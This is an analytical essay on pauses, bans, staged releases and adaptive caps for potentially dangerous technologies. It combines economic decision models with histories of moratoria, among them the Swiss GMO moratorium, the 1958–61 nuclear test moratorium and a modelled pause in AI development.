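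| Chance that a ban is lifted once the technology proves safe | Harm of 100 | Harm of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 45% | 0.45% |
| 80% | 18% | 0.18% |

When the harm is 100 and governments lift half of all bans that have lost their justification, a pause is better than a ban unless the pause has at least a 45% chance of lapsing. But when the harm is 10,000, a pause with a 1% chance of lapsing is worse than even a ban that nobody will ever lift, because the pause is worth 9 − 10 = −1 and the permanent ban is worth 0.

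If the harm were a hundred times greater, the quasi-option value would still be 9. A government that holds back avoids the harm with or without new information, so learning only gives it the chance to enjoy the benefits if the technology is safe. But the loss from a lapse rises in proportion to the harm. The more dangerous the technology might be, the less sense it makes to risk premature release to keep the option of using it.

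The inequality compares only the pause and the ban. With a harm of 100, releasing the technology immediately is worth 8, which may be better than both. The pause is worth more than that only if its chance of lapsing is below 10%, and the ban only if its chance of being lifted is above 89%. If a pause has a 20% chance of lapsing and a ban a 50% chance of being lifted, the pause is worth 7 and the ban 4.5. A government facing those odds should release the technology now, but one that could rely on its institutions should wait. With the larger harm, immediate release is worth 18 − 1,000 = −982, so the case for it no longer holds.

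### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a ban fully prevents premature release. This favours the ban, because legislatures repeal bans too. If μ is the chance that a ban ends before anyone knows the truth, the ban is better only when (λ − μ)pH > (1 − μ)(1 − r)(1 − p)b. The ban's advantage comes from being less likely than the pause to end too early. If both are equally likely to end too early, the ban has no advantage, however great the danger.

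A lapse does not always lead to a release, as the end of the WTO's moratorium showed, but the risk grows with the number of actors who could release the technology. If each of thirty states independently has a 3% chance of releasing it after a lapse, the chance that at least one does is about 60%.

A single figure for λ also does not show how often a moratorium comes up for renewal. A moratorium with a 5% chance of failing at each renewal has about a 40% chance of lapsing within ten renewals, even though the risk at each one may seem acceptable.

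The pause and the ban in the example are also simpler than most real restraints. A conditional moratorium may be less likely to lapse than a time-limited one, but it may also stay in force after the technology is proven safe. Adding a review clause to a ban should increase r and leave μ roughly unchanged, although the whaling review suggests that it may not increase r.

Estimates of λ have to come from the record of how moratoria have ended, and estimates of r from the history of prohibitions that outlived their reasons. The probability of danger is harder to establish for a technology that nobody has used. If that probability is 10%, with a harm of 10,000 and an even chance of lifting the ban, the ban becomes the better choice once the pause has more than a 0.45% chance of lapsing. If the probability of danger is 1%, that threshold rises to almost 5%. People who agree about the institutions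 and the size of the possible harm may therefore still disagree about which restraint to choose. The OECD points out that waiting may provide better information about unknown probabilities, but the choice between a pause and a ban has to be made before that information arrives.

The model also doesn't allow for officials who learn some or all of the truth and draw the wrong conclusion. *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies an activity that may cause an irreversible catastrophe once it has passed an unknown tipping point. A constitution cannot specify the right policy for every situation, so it has to leave decisions to officials whose beliefs may be biased. Guillouet and Martimort find that caps on the activity in its early stages can make society better off by limiting what those officials may do.

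Martimort and Guillouet make an earlier version of this argument in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, where they define the precautionary principle as a cap that nobody can adjust for a fixed period. They prove that such a cap is the best policy when the capped activity is unlikely to pass the tipping point early on, because officials would otherwise expand the activity too quickly. This supports a time-limited restraint that officials cannot end early, rather than an indefinite ban or an ordinary moratorium. The cap protects society from officials' mistakes only while it lasts, so someone still has to decide what follows it.

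### Can the prospect of learning favour acting sooner?

The original results of Arrow, Fisher and Henry apply when the choice is all or nothing, or when benefits rise in proportion to the amount done. But many decisions about technology are matters of degree, such as how many mines to license or how large a trial to allow. In these cases, a government that expects to learn more may have reason to do more at the start.

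*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) traces this objection to a 1980 paper by the economist Epstein. He considered how the value of a little more early action depends on the decision-maker's later beliefs. Better information tends to push those beliefs towards certainty, in one direction or the other. If the value of extra early action is a concave function of the beliefs (its graph bends downwards), spreading the beliefs out lowers its average, so the decision-maker should do less at first. If the function is convex (its graph bends upwards), the decision-maker should do more.

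One of Epstein's examples is a firm that must buy machines before it knows what its product will sell for, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, the firm should buy fewer machines when it expects to learn the price before hiring. If workers cannot easily replace them, it should buy more, even though it cannot resell the machines later. A likely reason is that the firm could not take advantage of a high price without enough machines.

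Narain and colleagues reply that the irreversibility effect still holds in this case if it is properly defined as a move towards the first choice that leaves the most freedom later, which is not necessarily the smallest investment. They also argue that the real exceptions are rather special and probably unimportant in practice. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, one exception arises when people are very unwilling to trade consumption between periods.

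This reply preserves the principle but makes it less useful to people who want to restrain a technology. If the principle is to keep options open, it supports a pause only where pausing is the more flexible choice. Pausing is plausibly more flexible when a government is deciding whether to release something that nobody can recall. This is less obvious when the government is deciding how much testing equipment to build or how many specialists to train, since doing too little now may leave it unable to respond later. A moratorium on release may therefore go well with heavy early investment in research and monitoring.

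### If holding back is also irreversible

In climate policy, both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so a government that delays cutting emissions cannot quickly undo the damage. But if it spends money on new power stations and global warming turns out to be less serious than it feared, it cannot get that money back. The OECD accepts that the same analysis can include both kinds of loss. The possibility of learning more then no longer automatically favours either acting or waiting.

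Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, model a pollutant that builds up over time. When there is little uncertainty about how much pollution will accumulate, they find no simple irreversibility effect, because the two kinds of irreversibility pull in opposite directions. When the uncertainty is large enough, they find that the government should cut emissions immediately. They also report an earlier result by Pindyck, who studied uncertainty about the cost of the damage instead of the amount of pollution. In his model, greater uncertainty was a reason to delay investing in cleaner equipment. Whether to wait when a danger is uncertain and irreversible therefore also depends on what people are uncertain about and what they would have to give up to prevent the danger.

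Holding back a technology can cause permanent losses too. A patient who dies during a moratorium on a treatment will not benefit when it ends. The hypothetical example includes that loss in the 9 that society gives up by waiting one period. The result changes when the restraint also deprives society of the benefits of later periods.

Suppose that a safe technology would yield a benefit of 10 in each of 100 periods after the first, not just in one, without discounting. A ban that is never lifted then forgoes an expected benefit of 900 instead of 9. With a harm of 100, the ban is better than the pause only when 10λ > 900(1 − r), where λ is the chance that the pause lapses and r is the chance that the ban is lifted promptly if the technology proves safe. Even if the pause were certain to lapse, r would have to be 99% for the ban to be better. With a harm of 10,000, the condition is 1,000λ >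 900(1 − r), which gives the same thresholds as the original example did for a harm of 100. If governments lift half of all unnecessary bans, for instance, the pause is better unless its chance of lapsing is above 45%. The size of the danger alone therefore does not justify a ban, because the lost benefits may be just as lasting.

Discounting would reduce the value of the later benefits, which would weaken the case against the ban. It would also reduce the weight of any harm that continued into later periods. If a catastrophe would permanently destroy the benefits of many other activities, its harm, even if counted only "once", has to include all of those lost benefits.

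Even a pause can be irreversible if it destroys the ability to go ahead later. For example, researchers may move to other fields, or a rival technology may become too well established to replace. In the original two-period example, suppose there is some chance that a delay of one period makes the technology permanently unavailable. If the harm is 100, the government should wait if that chance is below 1 in 9 and release the technology now if it is above. If the harm is 10,000, the government should wait even if it is certain to lose the technology by doing so.

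The loss from a delay depends on what the restraint covers. Minerals under the Antarctic ice will still be there if governments one day decide to mine them, so the mining ban only postpones any income they might bring. But when a moratorium covers a medical technique, some of the people it might have helped will die before the moratorium is lifted.

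## What if the risks can only be learned by using the technology?

The case for a pause in the example of the hypothetical technology depended on the assumption that everyone would learn after one period whether it was dangerous, even if nobody had released it. In reality, time may bring evidence about a danger, ways to protect people from it, or neither. If people can learn about a danger only by using the technology, they learn nothing about it during a pause, and they still have to choose between a limited trial, full use and no use.

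### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back, and they keep causing damage. Nobody knows at the start whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster has the same chance of happening each year, so every year without one makes it a little more likely that the technology is safe.

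In one numerical example, a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. By Bayes's rule, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. The best policy in this example is gradual adoption, which starts in the sectors where the technology would do the least damage and speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement justifies a longer delay because a disaster would do more damage and because a late start sacrifices relatively little of the very large future benefits.

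Acemoglu and Lensman also show that a government can improve on a free market by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others alone. They call this a regulatory sandbox, but it amounts to a time-limited moratorium on the riskiest uses. A fixed date works well here because the evidence builds up at a known rate.

That rate does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. Taken literally, this means people in an economy that had never used the technology would still become more confident each year that it was safe. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by pointing out that people can gradually recognize many misuses before a technology is in use everywhere. They accept that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risks.

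### Learning by doing

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that a technology's harms can be discovered only by using it. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering that a harmful technology is harmful equals the share of full use that the government allows in the first period. Use at a tenth of full scale has a one in ten chance of exposing the harm, and without any use there is no chance of discovering it. He calls the alternative, in which evidence arrives without any use, "lab learning".

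Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, but also causes damage of 4 per period if the technology is harmful. Without discounting, Gans's assumptions give the following best levels of use in the first period.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Nobody can learn | Use teaches and is reversible | Use teaches and is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
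| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 27%, a government that could learn nothing would refuse the technology. If it can learn from use, it should accept an expected loss in the first period for the chance of a benefit in the second. Irreversibility weakens this argument considerably. It makes the government more cautious at 20%, and it limits the range in which a pessimistic government should experiment. That range runs from 25% to 40% if use is reversible, but only to about 29% if it is not. (Gans gives wider ranges in his January 2024 manuscript, but these are the ones that follow from his payoffs.)

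Gans concludes that a pause is not necessarily the cautious choice when people can learn a technology's risks only by using it. His argument is convincing for harms that a society can absorb, such as the job losses and misinformation he mostly has in mind. It is less convincing for a catastrophe, because he treats a whole period of full-scale use as an acceptable experiment in his model.

He also says that tests before release work well for drugs and building materials, which behave in much the same way afterwards, but less well when the danger depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm, for example, might seem harmless in the short term but change behaviour more broadly once many people use it.

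Gans considers a single government, but notes that governments can learn from one another's policies. A country that pauses a technology may therefore still learn about its risks, even if all learning comes from use, because other countries will be using it. A worldwide moratorium removes that source of evidence to the extent that countries comply.

### A cap that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in a model where a firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology. The firm learns both by scaling up and by letting time pass. It can stay at its current level or go higher, but it cannot scale back down. The two kinds of learning can depend on each other. For example, a side effect may become visible only after many people have used the technology for several years, so neither a quick, large trial nor a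 long pause would reveal it.

The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it bears less of the harm than society does or keeps more of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which sets a maximum scale for each date. The firm may choose any scale up to that maximum. To set it, the regulator works out what scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The regulator can raise the maximum as it learns more but never lowers it, because nobody can undo scaling up. The strongest response to bad news is therefore to stop at the current scale.

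The regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. A rule is "robust" if, given this uncertainty, its worst-case result for society is at least as good as any other rule's. The adaptive speed limit is robust (Theorem 1). If the firm knows no more than the regulator, no rule can do better than the regulator's own choice of scale, so no rule can guarantee more than that. Under the speed limit, the firm can only match that choice or go slower. A firm that is more willing to take risks than society will go slower only if it has had bad news or thinks it worth waiting for more news, and in either case society also benefits from its caution.

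A rule is "time-consistent" if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule would do at least as well in every case and better in some. A regulator that follows such a rule does not need to bind itself in advance. According to Theorem 2, if there are finitely many possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only robust rule that is also time-consistent.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) explains why a hard limit can be safer than a tax. When harms are rare and extreme, as with a pandemic caused by biotechnology, each step without a disaster makes a firm slightly more confident. The firm may then be just confident enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. Under a tax that rises steadily with scale, this can lead to unlimited losses. A hard limit prevents such losses, provided that the regulator raises it only when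 its own evidence improves.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems compare ways of controlling a firm, such as caps and taxes, and leave the level of the cap to the regulator's judgment. They do not prove that an adaptive speed limit, or moving cap, is better than a ban or a fixed pause, because the regulator can set the cap at zero. A cap that stays at zero is a ban, and a cap that is zero until a certain date is a pause. If a regulator in full control would never start using the technology, the best adaptive speed limit is a ban.

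They do count against restraints that do not change in response to evidence. A regulator that followed Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule would extend a pause past its stated end date if new findings made the technology look more dangerous, and would lift a ban after learning that the technology was safe.

Theorem 2's guarantee of time-consistency also depends on the model's assumption that the regulator wants what is best for society and never changes its values. Such a regulator has no reason to abandon the cap, but a legislature under pressure from investors might still raise it too soon. Martimort and Guillouet assume that officials may be biased, and instead recommend a cap that nobody can adjust for a fixed period. Whether a cap should respond to new evidence therefore depends partly on how much we trust the people who will interpret that evidence.

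The results also require the technology to be either good or bad, with nothing in between. If it is bad, the harm must be zero when nobody uses it and must rise with scale. The regulator must be able to observe the scale and enforce the cap completely. This may be realistic for a few large mines, but much less so for experiments a small group could carry out in secret. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how anyone would enforce them.

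### Staged release, and where it fails

Now suppose people can find out whether the hypothetical technology is dangerous only by using it. With the original numbers (a 10% chance of danger, a harm of 100 and a benefit of 10 per period if it is safe), releasing it immediately is still worth 8. Waiting is worth 0 instead of 9, because the government learns nothing while it waits.

A staged release begins with a trial, perhaps at a tenth of full scale. Suppose the harm shrinks in proportion and the trial always reveals any danger. If the technology is safe, society gains 1 in the first period and 10 in the second. If it is dangerous, society loses 10 and stops. The expected value of a staged release is therefore 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.9, more than that of releasing the technology immediately or holding it back.

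The table adds a smaller trial and a greater harm. In the last column, any use at all can cause the whole harm.

| First step | Harm of 100, in proportion to scale | Harm of 10,000, in proportion to scale | Harm of 10,000 from any use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 8 | −982 | −982 |
| Trial at a tenth of full scale | 8.9 | −90.1 | −990.1 |
| Trial at a thousandth of full scale | 9.0 | 8.0 | −991.0 |
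| No use | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When harm grows in proportion to scale, even a technology that could do harm of 10,000 is worth testing if the first step is small enough. But a small trial may miss the danger. Suppose the government proceeds to full release whenever a trial reveals no harm. With a harm of 100, a trial at a tenth of full scale is better than immediate release only if it has more than a 90% chance of exposing a danger. With a harm of 10,000, a trial at a thousandth of full scale is better than no use only if that chance is above 99%. In Gans's model, a trial at a tenth of full scale would have only a 10% chance of exposing a danger. A real programme would probably need many small stages, with enough time between them for slow effects to appear.

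Staged release fails in the last column. For example, a laboratory organism that spreads by itself might do as much damage if it escaped from a small trial as from a large one, so even a small trial would reveal the danger only by causing the harm. A cap above zero then gives no protection, and it is slightly worse than full release because it reduces the benefits if the technology is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems can still apply if even the smallest possible step risks the full harm, but the best cap is then zero until waiting produces some evidence.

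Thresholds create a similar problem. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) concerns someone who draws on a reserve that will collapse at an unknown level. They can learn more about where that level is only by taking the reserve below its previous minimum, which either shows that the new level is safe or causes the collapse. A record of uneventful steps therefore shows how far it was safe to go, but doesn't rule out a collapse at the next step.

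### When time brings protection

Even if no trial is safe, a pause can be worthwhile if people use it to prepare defences, such as vaccines or better monitoring. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines this argument as it applies to advanced AI. Gan separates the danger of running existing systems ("state hazard") from the danger of building more capable ones ("step hazard"). A pause in development stops only the step hazard, so it lowers the total risk only if the safety research done in that time removes more future risk than the existing systems create during the pause.

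Gan illustrates this with a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways to slow AI development. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for development moved to safety research, reduces that chance to 15%. If the pause produced no safety knowledge, the chance would be about 76%. A pause that starts around month 16 or later, with the usual amount of safety research, increases the risk because the existing systems are so dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a later pause can be more valuable because stronger systems may make safety research more productive. In Gan's scenario, this added productivity changes the best starting date only if early safety knowledge also loses much of its value as systems improve.

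These figures follow from assumptions, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. A conditional moratorium can limit the danger, but this uncertainty means it may last for any length of time, while a time-limited one may end before the danger is low enough. In Gan's scenario, staying under a monthly limit on risk would take at least 17 months of safety research, and development must finish within 30 months. If the research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the limit and the deadline.

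### Which restraint suits which kind of ignorance

A pause suits a danger that people can study or prepare for without using the technology, and it should leave them free to do that work. If the technology is already in use, the pause must also achieve enough to outweigh the harm that existing use may cause in the meantime.

If only use can reveal the danger, a staged release is better than a ban or a moratorium, as long as the harm grows with scale and appears early enough to halt the release, and a regulator can enforce the limit on use at each stage. When harm takes ten years to appear, each stage has to last at least that long, so a staged release may take as long as a series of moratoria.

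A ban makes most sense when only use can reveal the danger, the first trial could cause all of the harm, and the harm would be very large. In that case, a pause would only postpone the same decision. The size of the harm matters because, if it is 100, the hypothetical technology is worth releasing immediately even if any use could cause all of the harm.

People may not know whether a trial would be safe, and they cannot find out by running one. That is a reason to start with a cap of zero and look for ways to contain a trial, since a reliable method would make a staged release possible. A ban that also forbids research into containment could prevent anyone from discovering that the ban was no longer necessary.

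## What happens when a time-limited moratorium reaches its end?

When a moratorium reaches its end date, the government that imposed it can renew it, replace it with permanent rules or let it lapse. If several governments share a moratorium, one of them may also break it. All of these have happened. In Germany, for example, a three-month moratorium led to a permanent phase-out.

The seven cases below are well known and ended in different ways. They are too selective a sample for calculating how often moratoria lapse or for estimating λ, the chance that a pause lapses before people know whether a technology is safe. They are more useful for learning what each party wanted as the deadline approached.

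| Restraint | Stated term | Actual length | Outcome | Rules ready at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments (1974–75) | Until scientists had assessed or contained the hazards | 7 months | Lifted into regulation | Provisional guidelines |
| US funding for gain-of-function research (2014–17) | Until the government adopted a new policy | 3 years 2 months | Lifted into regulation | A framework for reviewing projects |
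| Release of modified organisms in New Zealand (2001–03) | 2 years | 2 years | Lapsed | A law on case-by-case release |
| US assault weapons ban (1994–2004) | 10 years | 10 years | Lapsed | None |
| Nuclear testing (1958–61) | 1 year | 2 years 10 months | Broken | None |
| Growing modified crops in Switzerland (since 2005) | 5 years | Nearly 21 years so far | Renewed five times, now until the end of 2030 | None so far |
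| Germany's oldest nuclear plants (2011) | 3 months | 3 months | Hardened into a phase-out | A phase-out law, passed about two weeks later |

The first two were conditional moratoria with no end date, but they show what can happen when ending a pause depends on someone writing new rules.

### Endings with a rule in place

In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, issued guidelines in 1976. The scientists who had asked for the pause had good reason to agree on rules quickly, because they wanted to get back to work themselves.

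The US government took much longer over gain-of-function research, which here meant experiments that might make viruses such as avian flu, SARS and MERS more dangerous. In October 2014, it stopped funding these experiments until it could adopt a new policy. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause that December, when the health department released a framework for deciding which projects to fund. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, experts welcomed the framework, but some said it left key questions open, such as how journals should publish the results. The government could still lift the pause because the condition for ending it was only that a policy be in place, even one with gaps.

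New Zealand's moratorium followed a royal commission, which had advised the country to proceed cautiously with genetic modification while preserving its opportunities. The government used the two years to carry out the commission's recommendations (New Zealand Ministry for the Environment (2003), in *Managing Genetic Modification*). Parliament then voted 92 to 24 to allow releases case by case, despite a vigorous campaign to keep the country free of modified organisms (O'Neill (2003), in *NZ biotech welcomes govt's GM decision*). The new rules took effect at midnight on 29 October 2003, as the moratorium expired. Fickling (2003), in *New Zealand to allow trials of GM crops as two-year ban ends*, reported that two-thirds of New Zealanders wanted an extension. But the moratorium ended automatically, and its supporters lacked the majority in Parliament they needed to keep it.

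Supporters of the US assault weapons ban were in the same position in 2004, but Congress had prepared nothing to replace the ban, so the weapons it covered became subject only to ordinary federal gun laws. In New Zealand, by contrast, anyone who wanted to release a modified organism still had to persuade a regulator to allow it.

In Germany, a stricter policy replaced the moratorium. On 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended her coalition's decision to let nuclear plants run longer. She was under pressure from the opposition and the anti-nuclear movement, according to Global Issues' *Japan Atomic Woes Trigger Policy Review in Germany* (2011). The seven oldest plants shut down for three months while two commissions reassessed the risks.

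One of them, the Ethics Commission, reported on 30 May. According to the German Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*, the commission thought the risks might not have changed but people's perception of them had. It recommended closing all the plants within a decade, partly because less risky energy sources were available. Parliament passed a phase-out law by a large majority on 30 June, and the last plants closed in April 2023.

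The German moratorium became permanent because the pause gave a government that had recently supported nuclear power time to change its position, not because a review had found the plants to be more dangerous than anyone thought. Parliament was entitled to decide that a known risk was no longer acceptable, but it could have done so without three months of study.

### Switzerland: a five-year moratorium in its 21st year

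In November 2005, 55% of Swiss voters backed a five-year moratorium on genetically modified organisms in farming, according to Buhl, in *EU lockert Gentechnik-Regeln*. The government, parliament and the main business associations had opposed it. The moratorium stopped farmers from growing modified crops commercially but allowed field trials, so that researchers could study the risks before it ended. Its supporters also wanted Swiss farmers to be able to market their food as free of genetic modification, an aim that field trials could not address.

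In 2010, the Swiss parliament extended the moratorium by three years. A national research programme that ran from 2007 to 2011 found no environmental risks specific to genetically modified crops, but parliament extended the moratorium again in 2013, by four years. According to the Swiss Federal Council's explanatory report, *Erläuternder Bericht zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2020), the reasons given were public opposition and the marketing value of food without genetically modified ingredients.

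The law required the government to use the extra time to write rules for growing genetically modified and conventional crops in the same country. The government proposed such rules, along with special zones for modified crops. In 2017 parliament rejected both by a clear margin, extended the moratorium to the end of 2021 and removed the requirement to write the rules.

As that deadline approached, the government proposed another four years and asked interested groups for their views. Of the 116 that responded, 80% were in favour, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021). Supporters included 25 cantons and most of the organizations that represented farmers, food producers, retailers and consumers. Most business associations and the government's own expert committee on biosafety opposed the extension. The universities and the national science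 foundation took no position, saying that the decision did not rest on scientific criteria.

By then the main dispute was about gene editing, which can change a plant's DNA without adding any from another species. In September 2021, the lower house voted for an extension with no exceptions. On 2 December, four weeks before the moratorium was due to expire, the upper house voted to exempt some gene-edited organisms. The chamber's president broke a 21–21 tie, according to *Neue Verfahren in der Gentechnik*, a statement by the Swiss business federation economiesuisse.

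The two houses had not agreed on a law by 31 December 2021, and the moratorium expired. According to Infodienst Gentechnik's *Schweiz öffnet Moratorium ab 2024 für neue Gentechnik* (2022), a committee of the lower house had worked with the farmers' union on a compromise. It would extend the moratorium until the end of 2025 but require the government to draft rules by mid-2024 for approving gene-edited plants that contained no foreign DNA. Parliament passed this on 18 March 2022 and backdated it to 1 January. Switzerland had gone 11 weeks without a moratorium, but growers still needed a permit, so there was little time for anyone to take advantage of the gap.

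The government then missed its deadline, mainly because it wanted to see how the European Union would regulate the same plants. In September 2024, a parliamentary committee proposed a two-year extension to give the government more time. The committee did not consult the public because, it said in *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024), everyone's position was already known. The government asked for five years instead of two, partly to avoid having to extend the moratorium yet again, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Prolongation du moratoire actuel sur le génie génétique* (2025).

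Even some opponents of the moratorium were willing to renew it. The association of Swiss chemical and pharmaceutical companies, scienceindustries, called it hostile to research in *Standpunkte Frühjahrssession 2025* (2025), but supported a two-year extension while rejecting a five-year one. It wanted a modern law to replace the moratorium as soon as possible. In March 2025 the lower house voted 153 to 42 to extend the moratorium by five years (blue News' *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*). The upper house agreed in June, and the moratorium now runs until the end of 2030.

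The moratorium has been easy to renew partly because it affects most people very little. Shops may sell approved modified food, farmers may import modified feed and scientists may run field trials. The Swiss National Council's Committee for Science, Education and Culture found no discernible effect on the economy. But letting the moratorium lapse would have left the country with incomplete rules for growing modified crops. This fits the finding, in the model of renewal votes described earlier, that legislators pay most attention to what would apply if a temporary policy expired. Parliament therefore strengthened the case for renewal when it rejected the government's rules in 2017.

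The next deadline may be harder. In 2026 the European Union adopted looser rules that treat some gene-edited plants like conventional ones, and Schuller (2026), in *Gentech*, reported that both sides in Switzerland were calling for action. Opponents of genetic engineering had already submitted a popular initiative for stricter rules in February, which they said had more than 133,000 signatures (Marjanović, 2026, *New initiative wants to ban genetically modified meat*).

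### Nuclear testing: a promise that had already expired

The moratorium on nuclear testing began with a Soviet announcement in March 1958. Days after finishing its largest series of tests so far, the Soviet Union said it would stop testing and called on the other nuclear powers to do the same. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, this put political pressure on President Eisenhower. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American nuclear weapons, opposed a ban, and Eisenhower did not like to overrule it. But his science advisers saw advantages in limiting tests and thought it might be possible to verify other countries' compliance.

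Inspection had been in dispute for some time. Australian prime minister Robert Menzies later told his parliament that Western governments had proposed a meeting of experts on the subject in July 1957 and that the Soviet Union had not responded (Menzies (1961), in *Statement by the Prime Minister*). The experts met in Geneva in summer 1958 and concluded that a system for detecting tests was feasible. Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations on a treaty began.

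The United States and Britain stopped nuclear testing on 31 October 1958, after a last-minute series of American explosions in Nevada. According to TIME's *Nuclear Tests Stop*, they committed to stop for one year, provided the Soviet Union set off no explosions that they could detect.

That condition soon looked less useful. American scientists recalculated the results of an underground test from October 1958 and found that existing instruments could not reliably detect underground explosions smaller than 20 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The moratorium was also delaying new weapons, including a smaller warhead for the Minuteman missile. TIME's *Nuclear Test Debate*, published as the end of the moratorium approached, reported that the US government planned to move quietly towards testing again in 1960 unless the Soviet Union made concessions. According to the article, the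 government did not intend to set off an explosion as soon as the moratorium ended, or to walk out of the talks.

Eisenhower extended the American pledge by two months and then let it expire on 31 December 1959. He said the United States considered itself "free to resume" testing but would announce any tests in advance (Eisenhower, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). It would also continue to develop weapons in the laboratory. France, which had made no such pledge, tested its first bomb six weeks later. The United States and the Soviet Union did not test for 20 months after the American pledge expired, even though negotiators still had no treaty.

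On 31 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began the next day. The series probably took months to prepare, since it was large and included an explosion of about 50 megatons in October. President Kennedy had already been considering new American tests. He appealed to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to stop. When that failed, he ordered underground tests on 5 September.

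The Soviet Union ended the restraint that both countries had been observing, and it is usually said to have broken the moratorium. But the formal American pledge had expired long before, leaving only a promise to give notice. Neither government needed a vote or the other's consent to start again. Each also had reason to worry that the other was preparing in secret and that it would fall behind if it waited.

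The new tests spread a great deal of radioactive fallout and alarmed the public. *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a short history on the Atomic Archive website, credits this alarm with forcing governments to negotiate the treaty of 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground tests, which had been difficult to detect. The collapse of the moratorium therefore led within two years to a lasting but narrower ban.

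### Do legislators really review what they renew?

Supporters of sunset clauses expect an end date to make legislators reconsider whether a law is working, but there is little evidence on whether legislators do so. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, noted that there were few empirical studies, despite a growing body of theory. Kysar (2011) argues that sunset provisions do not tend to give American lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen, who studied the temporary laws Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is more optimistic and thinks such laws should be the norm in certain fields.

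Much of the practical experience comes from American states, where many government agencies close on a set date unless the legislature renews them. In Texas, a special commission examines each agency, holds public hearings and recommends whether to keep, reform or abolish it. The commission reviewed 13 bodies in 2024–25, and the legislature adopted a substantial share of its recommendations, according to the Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). This suggests that reviews can lead to changes, although it doesn't show whether the changes were improvements.

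Reviews may also lose their effect with repetition. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that the first rounds of review in American states probably dealt with the least useful agencies. The remaining agencies then learned how to survive one, and the process became routine. Unlike an agency, a moratorium has no staff to defend it, but the farmers and retailers who benefit from the Swiss moratorium can defend it in a similar way.

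The Swiss renewals were partly routine. In 2024 the parliamentary committee expected to learn nothing new from a consultation, and the government wanted a longer term so that it would not have to repeat the exercise. But the 2022 renewal did change policy, because supporters of gene editing obtained an order to write new rules in return for another extension. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, reports a similar effect with state agencies, where the threat of expiry gives legislators bargaining power over the executive. A deadline can therefore change policy even when nobody has looked closely at the evidence, if someone is prepared to withhold their vote.

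To make reviews more useful, the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022), a British body that supports parliaments abroad, recommends that a law with a renewable sunset clause also set out how the review will work. The law could, for example, require an independent reviewer to report to the legislature. A Swiss research programme did something similar, but parliament renewed the moratorium despite the programme's findings. Evidence about environmental risks could not settle whether Swiss farmers should have a distinctive product to sell.

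### Why the endings differed

The moratoria that ended in regulation all had a replacement rule ready, or nearly ready, when they ended. Rules are often ready because enough people want the moratorium to end, so writing them sooner may not be enough. New Zealand and Switzerland both paused the release of modified crops partly to give themselves time to prepare. New Zealand's government wanted to allow some releases and had the votes to pass a law within two years. Switzerland's government also drafted rules, but parliament did not want them.

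Public opinion was against modified crops in both countries, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. Swiss voters had imposed the moratorium through an initiative and could try to do so again, which probably made members of parliament more reluctant to let it lapse. Opponents in New Zealand had no comparable way to overrule a parliament that voted 92 to 24 against them.

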